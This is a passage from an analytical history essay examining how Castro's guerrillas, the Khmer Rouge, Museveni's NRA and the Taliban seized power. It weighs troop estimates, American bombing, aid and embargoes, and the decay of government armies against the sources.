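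Help from the cities mattered at least as much. In February 1957 País and other underground leaders visited Castro, bringing Herbert Matthews, a *New York Times* correspondent whose reports disproved claims that Castro was dead. Castro and his visitors agreed that the underground would build up the guerrilla force, form militias in all six provinces and prepare a general strike as the final blow. The guerrilla band kept shrinking until March, when middle-class recruits arrived from the cities. According to Sweig, País sent fifty men into the mountains, and these were probably the same recruits. If so, they more than tripled Castro's force. In Manzanillo, near the foot of the mountains, Celia Sánchez, a doctor's daughter, ran another supply line, which HistoryNet describes as vital to the early guerrillas.

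On 28 May 1957, about 127 guerrillas attacked the coastal garrison of El Uvero, which had about 140 soldiers, and forced it to surrender. Batista announced a "campaign of extermination". Weeks later, TIME reported that the army had not sighted the rebels and that Batista had sent out a new field commander.

Castro also benefited from the defeat of his rivals. In March 1957 the Student Revolutionary Directorate and an armed group loyal to Carlos Prío, the president Batista had overthrown, attacked the presidential palace, trying to kill Batista. More than forty of the attackers died, and Castro's movement took a truckload of the students' weapons. In May Prío's group landed an expedition in northern Oriente, and the army killed all but a few of its members. Sweig concludes that by the end of that month the 26th of July Movement looked like the only viable insurgent force in Cuba. The police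 killed País in July.

### The arms embargo and the failed general strike

In March 1958 the United States, Batista's patron and main supplier, suspended arms shipments to his government, but it did not switch to supporting Castro. Earlier that year American agents had seized a rebel boat, the *Orion*, with its weapons and arrested 36 men.

Batista still bought aircraft and tanks from Britain later that year, so the embargo did not leave the army without weapons. It probably hurt his officers' confidence more than the army's supplies, because the officers had counted on American backing, but that effect is harder to measure. The embargo also came before the army's largest offensive, so it was not simply a reaction to a government that had already lost.

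The movement's leaders still expected a general strike to bring Batista down, but the one they called for 9 April 1958 failed almost at once. *Comeback*, a news report from later that year, describes local leaders going into hiding and blaming one another. Guerrilla attacks in Oriente did not save the strike. According to TIME, the rebels could block roads and cut telephone lines almost at will, but the army slaughtered them in open battle.

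The strike failed partly because Batista had the union leadership on his side. Eusebio Mujal, who controlled the national labour federation, banned strikes and oversaw the dismissal of workers who took part in opposition activity. In return he won pay rises and other benefits for workers. The Communist party had long-standing ties with sugar workers, but many in Castro's movement were anti-communist and distrusted it. Sweig shows that a year earlier País had seen cooperation with the Communists as important to a successful strike.

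Historians disagree about who was responsible for the strike. Ramón Bonachea, who had links with the student Directorate during the war, and Marta San Martín argued in 1974 that Castro forced it on the underground to weaken its leaders, and several biographers followed them. Sweig used documents from Cuban government archives that earlier historians had not seen, and traced the initiative to the underground itself. As a result of the strike, the urban leaders lost their dominance within the movement, and in July most of them accepted that the revolution had to be run from the mountains.

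### Why the summer offensive failed

Batista began his only major offensive against the Sierra Maestra on 24 May 1958. Popular accounts often describe 10,000 to 12,000 soldiers fighting about 300 guerrillas. *May 24, 1958* (2009), a post on a history blog, puts the force at only six battalions, about a quarter of the army, with four doing most of the fighting. A quarter would be about 5,000 men if the army had 20,000. The blog is a weak source for exact figures, but it gives a plausible reason for the smaller force, which is that Batista kept most of his troops guarding sugar mills and sugar and coffee fields against rebel attacks.

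Those attacks were part of a deliberate campaign. In *«O Batista sin la zafra o la zafra sin Batista...»*, López Acón (2024) uses Cuban archives to study how Batista's opponents burned cane fields as economic sabotage. The title is a slogan meaning "either Batista without the harvest or the harvest without Batista". Burning cane far from the Sierra Maestra could therefore help Castro by tying down soldiers who might otherwise have been sent against him.

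The mountains offset the rest of the army's advantage in numbers, because troops had to advance along narrow routes where a few men with mines and rifles could stop a column. General Río Chaviano shared the command with General Eulogio Cantillo, who had taken no part in the 1952 coup.

In July Cantillo tried to avoid the ambushes by landing a battalion on the coast below Castro's headquarters. The guerrillas surrounded it. Castro had known its commander, Major José Quevedo, as a student and wrote to him during the siege urging him to give up. Quevedo surrendered after about ten days and later joined the rebels. The guerrillas handed captured soldiers over to the Red Cross, which eased the fear of surrender that Chenoweth and Stephan describe.

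The guerrillas also came close to losing. At the end of July Cantillo lured them into a trap near the village of Las Mercedes and killed about 70, a severe loss for such a small force. Castro proposed a ceasefire and Cantillo accepted. While the two sides negotiated, the guerrillas slipped back into the mountains.

By the time the offensive ended in defeat in early August, the army had lost roughly 200 dead and more than 400 prisoners, a small share of its strength. Batista could still have sent more battalions, but his soldiers now had little reason to think another offensive would work.

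### The army comes apart

Castro turned this military success into political leadership. In late 1957 he had rejected an alliance with other opposition groups because he disliked its terms. In July 1958 most of them signed a pact in Caracas on terms he had drawn up. He promised to restore the 1940 constitution and hold elections, and the movement's published programme respected private property and contained little to frighten the middle class. Many of the groups still distrusted one another and kept operating separately, but the announcement of the pact was a psychological blow to the government.

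In August Castro sent two columns west under Camilo Cienfuegos and Ernesto "Che" Guevara, an Argentine doctor who had joined him in Mexico. Their task was to cut Cuba in half. When Guevara reached the central province of Las Villas that autumn, guerrillas from several organisations were already there, and they joined forces with him.

In its memorandum of 3 November, the CIA still rated the army as the main obstacle to Castro. The guerrillas had almost paralysed land transport in Oriente but could hold only small towns, and only briefly. Army morale was getting worse. Soldiers resented giving up comfortable posts for combat, and officers were profiting from corruption in the war zones. But the CIA found little sign that important parts of the army were about to change sides. It also found that the public was not close to actively supporting Castro, partly because the economy was doing well.

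Cuba held a presidential election that same day, and Batista's chosen successor, Andrés Rivero Agüero, won. At least three-quarters of the electorate did not vote. Three weeks later the CIA's *The Situation in Cuba* (1958), a joint estimate by several American intelligence agencies, concluded that the rebels probably could not overthrow the government within the next few months, but that the army could not suppress them without better training, equipment and motivation. US Army and Air Force intelligence said they could not identify any leader in the Cuban army capable of removing Batista.

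The first of these forecasts was wrong within six weeks. On 27 November the government arrested many officers, some for plotting against it and others for refusing to fight. According to the CIA's *Developments in Cuba Since Mid-November* (1958), the government also retired General Martín Díaz Tamayo on suspicion of involvement and put Cantillo under close watch, although he still commanded in Santiago. Business circles increasingly wanted a military junta that would remove Batista and keep Castro out.

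That memorandum is dated 16 December, about two weeks before Batista fled, so its evidence of collapse does not depend on hindsight. By then the rebels controlled Oriente except for Santiago and a few besieged towns, and the CIA warned that tired units might defect to them one by one. The November estimates were based on equally good information, but they forecast that the stalemate would last. Army morale had been deteriorating for months, but it was very hard to predict when the army would stop fighting.

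General Francisco Tabernilla, the head of Batista's armed forces, later said that garrisons in Las Villas had surrendered without firing a shot. Guerrillas had destroyed the main bridges, so many posts could not expect supplies or rescue. On 17 December the American ambassador, Earl Smith, told Batista that Washington no longer believed he could control the country.

At the end of December Guevara led a few hundred men against a much larger garrison in Santa Clara, the capital of Las Villas. The army had sent an armoured train with several hundred soldiers and a large supply of weapons. The guerrillas derailed the train by tearing up the track and persuaded the men aboard to surrender. The captured weapons helped the guerrillas take most of the city.

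Meanwhile, Cantillo met Castro on 28 December and agreed to a truce, after which the Santiago garrison would join the rebels on the 31st, but he went to Havana instead. Batista fled to the Dominican Republic in the early hours of 1 January 1959, leaving Cantillo in charge of the army. Cantillo then tried to arrange a new government.

Castro refused to recognise it. He called a general strike, which succeeded this time, and ordered Guevara and Cienfuegos to march on Havana. The Santiago garrison surrendered. Barquín, newly out of prison, took over the main army camp in the capital and arrested Cantillo, then handed the camp to Cienfuegos without a fight. Within about three days of Batista's departure, a few hundred guerrillas had taken Havana's main bases from thousands of soldiers.

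### Who won the war?

The most influential answer, Guevara's, credits the victory mainly to the guerrillas in the mountains. He made this case in articles and edited war diaries published between 1959 and 1964, and later developed it into the foco theory, which held that a small guerrilla nucleus could start a revolution elsewhere. Sweig calls the Cuban part of the story a founding myth, in which a handful of bearded rebels with peasant support defeated a standing army on their own.

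The military record supports Guevara fairly well. The guerrillas defeated Batista's summer offensive with fewer than a thousand fighters in the whole country. The underground's biggest efforts, the Santiago uprising and the April strike, had both failed. *Civil Resistance or Rebellion* (Carrington 2013) likewise describes a relatively small band overthrowing Batista and notes that crowds did not fill the streets until he had fled.

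Sweig's case is strongest on how the guerrillas survived. She finds that in 1957 they depended completely on the underground for weapons, ammunition, medicine, clothing, money and even food. The underground also handled much of their publicity and contacted dissident officers. Ricardo Alarcón, a former student organiser who became president of Cuba's National Assembly, told her that when Guevara criticised the urban leaders, "he really didn't know what he was talking about".

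But in the spring of 1957 the underground was not yet a powerful national organisation. Sweig's evidence shows that País often did not know whom to contact in other provinces, and that his colleagues there answered slowly or not at all. Her detailed account ends in mid-1958, so it is a better guide to how the guerrillas reached the summer offensive than to how they won afterwards.

Castro paid tribute to the peasants after the victory, and some had joined the guerrillas, but the core remained middle class throughout, according to the United States Army Special Operations Command study. Kamrava (2019), in *From Rebellion to Revolution*, sees this as typical of planned revolutions, whose recruits are mostly educated young people from better-off urban families. He also describes the 26th of July Movement as much more loosely organised than the Bolshevik party.

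Scholars agree less about the role of urban workers. *The Role of the Urban Working Class in the Cuban Revolution*, a working paper, notes that many foreign scholars consider it minimal while Cuban accounts stress it, and suggests that ideology may have influenced both. The failure of the April strike supports the foreign scholars' view. The January strike succeeded, but it is weaker evidence for the Cuban view because Batista had already gone.

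The winning force was small on either account. The 7,300 guerrillas of December 1958 were about 0.1% of a population of more than six and a half million, and the army study puts the active urban opposition only in the thousands. Together, the two groups were probably still a much smaller share of the population than the average nonviolent campaign in Chenoweth's data. The coalition was large only if we also count the people who gave money or shelter, the businessmen who wanted Batista gone, and the soldiers who surrendered. Many of them had not chosen Castro, but by the end of 1958 very few would fight for Batista.

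## How did the Khmer Rouge come to rule Cambodia?

Unlike Castro's guerrillas, the Khmer Rouge ("Red Khmers"), Cambodia's communists, had a foreign army on their side. For the first two years of their war, the North Vietnamese army did most of the fighting against the Cambodian government and trained the Khmer Rouge to take over that role. The Khmer Rouge captured the capital, Phnom Penh, on 17 April 1975 and ruled until Vietnam, by then their enemy, overthrew them in 1979.

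General Sutsakhan, who led the government in its last four days, later described the war for the US Army in *The Khmer Republic at War and the Final Collapse* (1978). He had inside knowledge, but also reason to blame the defeat on Vietnamese troops and a lack of American help.

### A marginal party

Prince Norodom Sihanouk dominated Cambodia until 1970, first as king and then as head of state. In neighbouring Vietnam, the United States was defending the South against communist North Vietnam and its southern allies, the Viet Cong. Sihanouk declared Cambodia neutral, but he let the Vietnamese communists keep bases on his side of the border and bring in supplies through the country's main port. Sutsakhan estimates that they had about 50,000 men in Cambodia by 1969.

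Sihanouk was much harsher with communists at home. Several thousand had left for North Vietnam after the 1954 peace settlement. Those who stayed ran a small underground party, which Pol Pot led from the early 1960s. Between 1965 and 1967, Sihanouk's repression drove several dozen intellectuals, mostly teachers and students, into the countryside. There they joined veterans of the war against the French and began a minor insurgency.

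Estimates of the insurgents' strength before 1970 are rough. Owen and Kiernan (2015), in *Making More Enemies than We Kill?*, give "possibly one thousand guerrillas" in 1969, while other estimates go up to just under 10,000. *Khmer Rouge Armed Forces*, a 2019 post on a Cambodian blog, describes a core of only three scattered companies in 1970, which would normally mean a few hundred men. The blog is the weakest source, but on any of these estimates the group was no danger to the government by itself.

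The Khmer Rouge also had little prospect of finding a patron. North Vietnam needed access to Cambodian territory more than a Cambodian revolution, and Sihanouk was already giving it that access.

### The coup and Sihanouk's alliance with his enemies

On 18 March 1970, while Sihanouk was abroad, Cambodia's legislators removed him from office. They accused him, among other things, of letting Vietnamese troops occupy Cambodian territory. General Lon Nol, the prime minister, took charge and demanded that the Vietnamese leave. A court later sentenced Sihanouk to death in his absence.

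The new government could not enforce its demand. Its army had fewer than 35,000 men and a mixture of French, American and communist-bloc equipment that was hard to maintain. For years Sihanouk had used the soldiers to build roads and dams, so they had done little military training.

According to Sutsakhan, Chinese envoys at first told Lon Nol that China would treat his quarrel with Sihanouk as an internal matter if Cambodia kept its bases and supply routes open to the Vietnamese communists and supported them with propaganda. Lon Nol refused. If this account is right, China might have abandoned Sihanouk had Lon Nol accepted.

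Sihanouk settled in Beijing and formed a united front and a government in exile with the Cambodian communists he had been persecuting. Three of their best-known figures, Khieu Samphan, Hu Nim and Hou Yuon, took senior posts. Sutsakhan believed these three meant to use Sihanouk's name while they built their own strength, and then to overthrow him. More radical members of the front did not want him as its president.

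Sihanouk's name was valuable because many Cambodians still supported him. In late March crowds in several provincial towns demonstrated for his return, and Lon Nol's troops killed several hundred people. The scale of the protests suggests that the prince had a real following, although Sutsakhan attributes the unrest in one province to Vietnamese agitators, who may have encouraged it. Because Sihanouk had allied with the communists, villagers who knew nothing about Marxism could join the insurgency out of loyalty to him.

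Sihanouk had little control over the people who fought in his name. His supporters held few of the front's lower posts, which mattered most in the villages. In February and March 1973 his Khmer Rouge allies finally let him visit the territory they held. According to *The Bombing* (2025), a book chapter reposted on a history blog, they photographed him in their black clothes and checked scarf but did not let him meet any peasants. They gained useful publicity from the visit without giving him a chance to build his own support.

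### The North Vietnamese army's part

On 29 March 1970, eleven days after the coup, Vietnamese communist forces attacked the Cambodian army. By early May they occupied most of the provinces along the border with South Vietnam. American and South Vietnamese troops then invaded eastern Cambodia to destroy the communist bases, and the Americans withdrew by the end of June. Large parts of the north and north-east remained outside the government's control.

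The Vietnamese handed the administration of this territory to Sihanouk's front, which gave the Khmer Rouge villages to govern and people to recruit. They also built an army for the front. According to Sutsakhan, recruits trained at centres in Cambodia and southern Laos, then joined Vietnamese units to gain combat experience. Once Vietnamese commanders judged a Cambodian unit competent, they let it operate more or less independently. Cambodian battalions and regiments took over more of the war from 1972, and full divisions appeared from mid-1974.

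The US Holocaust Memorial Museum says that the Cambodian communists had few troops in the field in 1970 and relied on the North Vietnamese for most of the fighting. In a memorandum from early in the war, the CIA counted 30,000 to 35,000 Vietnamese combat troops in Cambodia and 15,000 to 30,000 Khmer communists, whom it rated as less capable.

North Vietnamese troops also inflicted the government's worst defeat of these years. In August 1971 Lon Nol launched Chenla II, an operation to reopen the road to Kompong Thom, a provincial capital that had been cut off by land for almost a year. His general staff warned him that a rapid advance would leave a long column open to attack from the side. The troops reached Kompong Thom in October, and Lon Nol held celebrations. Within days a North Vietnamese division, reinforced by two regiments, cut the column into pieces.

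By the time the operation ended in December, the army had lost roughly ten battalions with their equipment, plus the equipment of ten more. According to HistoryNet, the losses included many of its best troops, and the army had still not recovered in early 1972. The Khmer Rouge later faced an army that another country's soldiers had already badly damaged.

Most North Vietnamese troops had left by the end of 1972, according to the museum, and the Khmer Rouge then relied mainly on China for weapons. The CIA's *Hanoi's Proxy War in Cambodia* (1973) acknowledged that Cambodians were now doing most of the fighting, but argued that without North Vietnam they "would not exist as a viable military and political force". The Nixon administration was still bombing Cambodia at the time, which was easier to defend if the enemy was North Vietnam. The CIA's judgment nonetheless fits what happened in the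 first two years.

Some Vietnamese help continued. The website Cartalana puts North Vietnamese strength in Cambodia at 26,200 in December 1974, including 12,000 combat troops, and says that Pol Pot acknowledged North Vietnamese artillery support in the final offensive. By then the two sides sometimes fought each other, so the Vietnamese presence only partly helped the Khmer Rouge.

### How large did the Khmer Rouge become?

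The figures below come from people who counted different things. The 1971 estimate is from the CIA's *The Force Levels, Capabilities, and Intentions of Communist Forces in Cambodia, 1971-72*.

| Date | Estimated strength | Who the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | possibly 1,000 | Guerrillas | Owen and Kiernan |
| End of 1970 | 12,000–15,000 | All forces of Sihanouk's front | Sutsakhan |
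| 1971 | 5,000–10,000 | Khmer communist troops | CIA |
| November 1971 | 18,000–25,000 | All forces of the front | Sutsakhan |
| 1972 | 35,000–40,000 | All forces of the front | Sutsakhan |
| 1973 | over 200,000 | Troops and militia | Owen and Kiernan |
| April 1975 | 68,000 | The army that completed the conquest | *Khmer Rouge Armed Forces* |

The apparent fall between 1973 and 1975 is probably because the earlier figure includes militia. Not everyone in the front's forces in 1970 or 1971 was a Khmer Rouge supporter, since they included followers of Sihanouk and deserters from the government's army. The estimates all show that the insurgency grew enormously, much of it before the North Vietnamese handed over most of the fighting.

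### Did American bombing create the Khmer Rouge army?

American B-52s bombed Cambodia from 1969 until 15 August 1973, at first in secret. The early targets were Vietnamese bases, but the raids later supported Lon Nol's army across much of the country. Owen and Kiernan estimate that about 500,000 tons of bombs fell, roughly three times the tonnage dropped on Japan in the Second World War. Kiernan has estimated that the bombing probably killed 50,000 to 150,000 people.

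Many writers have repeated a much larger figure, 2.7 million tons, which Owen and Kiernan calculated in 2006. They withdrew it in 2010 after the anthropologist Holly High told them that bomb loads in one of the Pentagon's databases had an extra zero. They still could not explain why an extra zero had inflated the total about fivefold instead of tenfold, and they asked High's team to publish its data. The lower figure is close to the 539,000 tons that Kiernan had calculated in 1989.

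Owen and Kiernan argue that the bombing helped the Khmer Rouge by pushing the Vietnamese communists deeper into Cambodia, where they had more contact with the insurgents, and by driving angry and frightened villagers to join a movement that had seemed unlikely to win. Cultural Survival, an organisation that defends indigenous peoples' rights, reports that the Khmer Rouge used the devastation in their recruitment propaganda.

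Chhit Do, a former Khmer Rouge official who saw the effects of the bombing, said villagers were so terrified after raids that they "were ready to believe what they were told". He said their dissatisfaction with the bombing led them to keep cooperating with the Khmer Rouge, join it and send their children to join. CovertAction Magazine, a strong critic of American foreign policy, reprints his account. His account is good evidence that the bombing brought in some recruits, but one official could not know how many would have joined anyway.

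Critics object to treating the bombing as the main explanation. Quillette's *Kissinger and Cambodia* (2023) accepts that the bombing caused death and destruction, but argues that blaming the United States for the Khmer Rouge's rise leaves out most of the story by starting near its end.

The dates support part of this objection. The heaviest bombing cannot explain the insurgents' early growth, though earlier raids may have contributed. By Sutsakhan's count, the insurgents already had 35,000 to 40,000 troops in 1972. According to Cultural Survival, nearly half of the bombs fell in the last six months of the campaign, from February to August 1973.

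The increase from 1,000 guerrillas to more than 200,000 troops and militia is also weak evidence for the effect of bombing alone, because during the same four years Sihanouk joined the insurgents, and the North Vietnamese captured territory for them and trained their soldiers. An organisation that governs villages can also force people to serve, whatever they think of the bombing.

A stronger test would compare recruitment in heavily bombed villages with recruitment in similar villages that suffered few raids. It would need local records of who joined and when, and the Pentagon's records of where the bombs fell. American aircraft often attacked places where the insurgents were already strong, so the test would also have to account for earlier support. Otherwise, villages that had supported the Khmer Rouge before the raids would look as if the raids had converted them.

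The bombing also helped the government on the battlefield. Sutsakhan recalls that most observers expected its army to collapse as soon as the raids stopped, but it survived for another twenty months. The bombing probably gave the Khmer Rouge more recruits while making it harder for them to win quickly. Whether they would have lost without the bombing is much less certain, given how much they owed to the coup and the North Vietnamese army.

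### The decay of Lon Nol's army

The government had plenty of volunteers in 1970, especially among students, and expanded its army to 110,000 men by June. It sent recruits to the front in requisitioned trucks after a few weeks' training, and people called them "24-hour soldiers". Commanders created more units by splitting existing ones in half and filling the gaps with recruits. Many of the new units broke in their first battle.

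Lon Nol wanted a still larger army. In 1971 he gave the Americans a plan for 600,000 men, nearly a tenth of the population. American and Cambodian officials agreed on a force of 220,000 the following year, but officers listed "phantom" soldiers on their rolls, whose pay they could collect. This left units weaker than they looked on paper. There were also widespread reports of officers selling weapons to the insurgents.

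Many real soldiers were paid late or not at all, and some did not have enough rice. *The Decay* (2025), a chapter on the same history blog as the account of Sihanouk's visit, reports that the government's food price index (1949 = 100) rose from 348 in March 1970 to 1,095 at the end of 1972 and 11,052 at the end of 1974. Even if these figures are slightly exaggerated, as the chapter suggests, a soldier whose wages arrived months late could buy far less with them.

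The politicians who had removed Sihanouk could not agree on how to replace him. Lon Nol had a stroke in February 1971 but returned to office two months later. He and two other coup leaders, Sirik Matak and In Tam, formed rival parties and competed for support in the army. By early 1975 senior officers were telling Sutsakhan that disputes between civilian and military authorities had made their jobs impossible.

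American analysts saw how weak the government was well before it fell. In December 1973 they predicted that it would survive the coming dry season, but that this would be a "very close call". They recalled this forecast in the CIA's *SNIE 57-1-74* (1974).

Many of Lon Nol's soldiers were still willing to obey his government and kept fighting, even as it was losing its ability to pay, feed and supply them. In November 1974 one garrison 14 kilometres from Phnom Penh held out for nearly three weeks against a force the army estimated at two or three regiments, then recaptured the positions it had lost. In Petrograd in 1917, by contrast, almost no one would defend the government.

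### The Mekong closes and American aid runs out

By mid-1974 the Khmer Rouge had cut the land routes between Phnom Penh and the provincial capitals. The city, crowded with refugees, depended on ships bringing food, fuel and ammunition up the Mekong River from South Vietnam. In December five convoys got through, though four came under attack.

In January 1975 the Khmer Rouge attacked government positions along the Mekong and mined the river, which stopped the supply convoys. American aircraft began flying in supplies on 16 February, and 30 to 40 rockets and shells hit the airfield each day. On 1 April Neak Luong, the government's main stronghold on the lower Mekong, fell after a long siege. The Khmer Rouge captured six howitzers there and could now move the besieging troops towards the capital.

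Lon Nol left the country the same day. Politicians and officers had persuaded him to go, hoping the Khmer Rouge would negotiate once he was gone, but the Khmer Rouge were about to win and had no reason to compromise.

The army depended on the United States for its ammunition, which took up 87% of American military aid in the 1974 financial year. Congress had ended the bombing in 1973 and now declined to approve the extra aid President Gerald Ford requested. American embassy staff left by helicopter on 12 April, and supply flights stopped on the 14th. That day a government pilot dropped four bombs on the military headquarters while the cabinet was meeting there. The Khmer Rouge captured the airport on the 15th.

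More aid might have delayed the government's defeat, but it would not have solved the problems that had been weakening the army since 1970. Sutsakhan later claimed that as little as $50 million in aid could possibly have turned the battle, since the government still had more troops than its enemy. This is hard to believe, because the money would not have reopened the Mekong in time, and he says that when he took command in March he told his friends he could not reverse the military situation.

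On 16 April the government offered to transfer power to Sihanouk's side in return for an immediate ceasefire, but he rejected the offer early the next morning. Later that morning a general went on the radio to tell the troops to raise white flags. A Khmer Rouge soldier interrupted him and shouted that the Khmer Rouge had come as victors, not negotiators.

### Was this still a small vanguard?

The Khmer Rouge meet all three conditions for a counterexample to the claim that small armed groups have poor odds whatever condition the government is in. They had perhaps a thousand fighters in a country of about seven million when the war began, and they captured the capital by force. Unpaid soldiers, runaway inflation and the American warning of December 1973 are clear evidence that the state was failing before the final offensive.

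By 1975, the winning force was no longer small. Its 68,000 soldiers were about 1% of the population, compared with about 0.1% for Castro's guerrillas in December 1958. If the estimate of more than 200,000 troops and militia is right, the share was close to 3%, slightly above the average participation in nonviolent campaigns in every period Chenoweth reports. The case therefore provides little evidence on whether a few thousand people can defeat a government's army by themselves.

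The leadership remained tiny and secretive. Sihanouk was the public face of the movement, and even its enemies knew little about the people in charge. When Sutsakhan wrote his history in 1978, he had to piece together Pol Pot's rise from a French newspaper article and reports of a recent radio broadcast, which contradicted each other on basic facts about the party.

The Khmer Rouge are a good example of a small core taking control of a very large coalition. North Vietnam wanted secure bases and supply routes for its war in the South, and many of Sihanouk's supporters wanted him back in power. Neither had to want a government run by Pol Pot to support the coalition. But the party kept control of the organisation in the villages and, increasingly, of the army, so its leaders took power when Phnom Penh fell.

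## Do later seizures of power follow the same pattern?

The Khmer Rouge began with perhaps a thousand guerrillas and took Phnom Penh with tens of thousands of soldiers. Two later movements started even smaller. Yoweri Museveni's National Resistance Army (NRA) seized power in Uganda in January 1986, and the Taliban, an Islamist movement, first captured Afghanistan's capital, Kabul, in September 1996. The Taliban who retook Kabul in August 2021 and the Syrian rebels who took Damascus in December 2024 were already large, experienced forces when they began their final offensives. In all four of these later cases, the government's army had split, decayed or ceased to exist by the time the capital fell.

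### Uganda, 1981–1986

Museveni held senior government posts before he became a rebel. He had recruited thousands of fighters into a force called FRONASA for the war that overthrew the dictator Idi Amin in 1979. According to Conciliation Resources, a peacebuilding organisation, these fighters joined the new national army, the Uganda National Liberation Army (UNLA), but most stayed loyal to Museveni. He became defence minister, then vice-chairman of the military commission that removed President Godfrey Binaisa in May 1980. That December, the former president Milton Obote returned to power in an election that many people thought was fraudulent, and Museveni failed to win a seat in parliament.

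Museveni took up arms early in 1981. UCDP, the conflict data programme at Uppsala University, counts 35 people in the NRA at its first attack, all of them former FRONASA fighters. Cultural Survival says he went into the bush with 26 men. Both figures leave out the FRONASA veterans who were still serving in the government's army. The first attack prompted more of these trained soldiers to desert and join him.

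Students joined too, but most recruits came from villages in the Luwero Triangle, a farming area north-west of the capital, Kampala. The NRA had about 900 members by the end of 1981 and some 20,000 before it took power. The 20,000 were about 0.14% of Uganda's roughly 14 million people, slightly more than the share of Cubans fighting for Castro in December 1958, which was 0.1%.

The UNLA was better equipped than the guerrillas and had British assistance, but it treated the people of Luwero as the enemy. Country Studies' *The Second Obote Regime* describes soldiers forcing civilians into internment camps, assuming that anyone outside the camps supported the guerrillas, and looting farms, even taking the roofs and door frames. This probably helped the NRA recruit, as the Cuban army's brutality had helped Castro, although it is hard to separate anger at the army from loyalty to Museveni.

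Obote fell because his own officers turned against him, not because a patron abandoned him. When the United States condemned his army's abuses in August 1984, the British government did not agree, Cultural Survival reports. Many soldiers from the Acholi, a northern people, believed he gave the best posts to his own Langi community while the Acholi did most of the fighting. Acholi officers led a coup in July 1985, and General Tito Okello became head of state.

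The coup split the army in the middle of a war. Okello won over several smaller rebel groups, but Museveni held out. By the time he signed a peace agreement with Okello in Nairobi in December, his NRA controlled western Uganda. It captured Kampala a month later, and the rest of the UNLA had disintegrated by March.

The NRA was already a serious army by the time of the coup, so it might have won anyway, but it would have had to beat a more united opponent. Its war had also helped to split the government's army, because Acholi soldiers resented their losses in the fighting. The NRA therefore helped to bring about the coup that made its victory easier, much as Bolshevik agitation helped to weaken the Petrograd garrison.

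The winners wrote much of the war's history, so accounts of it also need some care. Schubert, in *Guerrillas Don't Die Easily*, interviewed people who had fought for the NRA, including women and children, and found that their stories differ from the official one. The story of a few dozen men who beat an army is true but, like Guevara's account of Cuba, leaves out much of the help they had.

### The Taliban's first rise, 1994–1996

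By 1994 Afghanistan hardly had a state left to capture. Mohammad Najibullah's communist government survived for three years after the Soviet army left in 1989 but fell in 1992 after Moscow cut off its funds, as Clark (2021) recalls in *Afghanistan's conflict in 2021 (2)*. The mujahedin, the Islamist and regional factions that had fought the communists, then divided up the old army's units and weapons and fought one another. President Burhanuddin Rabbani and his commander, Ahmad Shah Massoud, held Kabul, but rival commanders ran most of the country.

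The Taliban emerged in the southern province of Kandahar in 1994 under a village cleric, Mullah Mohammad Omar. By the movement's own account, he started with a few dozen religious students who wanted to rid the area of predatory militias. Nobody can check that number, but the group was certainly small. It took the city of Kandahar that November and Herat, the main city in the west, in September 1995. By 1996 it had tens of thousands of fighters, including many from religious schools in Pakistan.

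The Taliban grew mainly because Pakistan gave them money, fuel and weapons, and because many local commanders joined them or took payment to stand aside rather than fight for a government that could not help them.

The Taliban did much worse against troops who were willing to fight. Massoud drove them back from Kabul in March 1995, and they took the city in September 1996 only after he had withdrawn north with most of his men. He kept fighting them from there for another five years. The Taliban defeated small armies one by one, many of which changed sides.

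Of the four cases, the Taliban's seizure of power is the clearest example of state collapse, because the government had lost control of most of the country before the Taliban existed. It is also a poor guide to how a small group might defeat a government that still has a national army.

### Afghanistan in 2021: a weak army and a strong opponent

An American-led invasion removed the Taliban from power in 2001, and they spent most of the next twenty years fighting to regain it. In January 2021, seven months before Kabul fell, they had about 60,000 core fighters and another 90,000 local militiamen, according to *Afghanistan's Security Forces Versus the Taliban* (Schroden, 2021). Pakistan gave them sanctuary, training, supplies and advice.

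The Afghan government listed 288,702 soldiers and police in July 2020. After subtracting support staff and those absent on a normal day, Schroden estimated that about 180,000 were available to fight. Around 96,000 of them were soldiers, about one and a half times the number of core Taliban fighters. Batista's army, by contrast, had outnumbered Castro's guerrillas by more than twenty to one.

Earlier official totals were even less reliable. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How the Afghan Army Collapsed Under the Taliban's Pressure* cites a Washington Post investigation that found the Afghan government could confirm only 254,000 of a supposed 352,000 soldiers and police. Commanders had invented "ghost soldiers", as Lon Nol's officers had in Cambodia.

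Schroden concluded that the Taliban would have a slight military advantage if the Americans left, and that this advantage would probably grow. Before the final offensive, the Afghan forces were already losing about 30% of their people a year, and desertions made up two-thirds of the army's losses in 2020. Schroden's *Lessons from the Collapse of Afghanistan's Security Forces* (2021) adds that the government controlled 217 of 407 districts in November 2017 but only 129 in April 2021. By then, Taliban-held areas effectively surrounded 15 of the 34 provincial capitals.

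### How the United States' withdrawal weakened the army

In February 2020 the United States signed an agreement with the Taliban to withdraw all its troops and contractors. The Afghan government was not a party to it. President Joe Biden confirmed the withdrawal in April 2021. SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), a report by the US inspector general for Afghan reconstruction, lists the decision to withdraw first among six short-term causes of the collapse.

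Afghan government forces first lost American air support. According to Clark, American aircraft dropped 7,423 munitions in 2019 and 1,631 in 2020, almost half of them before the agreement. The Taliban could now gather large forces around isolated bases with little fear of American bombing.

Between April and June 2021, the Afghan air force lost three-quarters of the American-funded contractors who maintained its aircraft. Haibatullah Alizai, a former army chief, told SIGAR that contractors had been able to repair a damaged Black Hawk helicopter in 24 hours. After June, it had to be sent to Dubai for weeks or months.

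This mattered so much because the army and police had spread their forces over thousands of checkpoints and small outposts. Politicians wanted to show that the government was present everywhere. The Taliban had cut many of the roads, so the outposts increasingly depended on aircraft to deliver food and ammunition and evacuate wounded soldiers, just as the aircraft were breaking down.

### How the outposts surrendered

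Negotiated surrenders often began with a siege. The Taliban cut the road to an outpost and waited for supplies to run down. They then telephoned its commander or sent village elders, offering to spare the men if they handed over their weapons. In Laghman province in May 2021, elders spent ten days negotiating over seven outposts, and at least 120 soldiers and police received safe passage to the provincial centre.

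The offer was attractive because the elders' main argument, that no reinforcements were coming, was often true. Many soldiers and police had gone months without pay, and in some places the Taliban gave them 5,000 afghanis for the journey home. A former official described to SIGAR how one departure led to another. Police officers took the money and left, then nearby soldiers assumed that the police had made a deal and ran for fear of being killed. The Taliban also posted pictures of captured weapons and buildings online, so news of each surrender reached the next garrison quickly. (Theories of cascading surrender try to explain this kind of chain reaction.)

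Resistance to the Taliban was very uneven. Ruttig and Sadat, in *The Domino Effect in Paktia and the Fall of Zurmat*, describe a district centre that held out for almost two months under siege, while 11 of the 14 districts in the same province fell within six days. From 6 August 2021, the Taliban captured 33 of Afghanistan's 34 provinces in ten days. By the time President Ashraf Ghani fled on 15 August, six of the army's seven corps had surrendered or dissolved.

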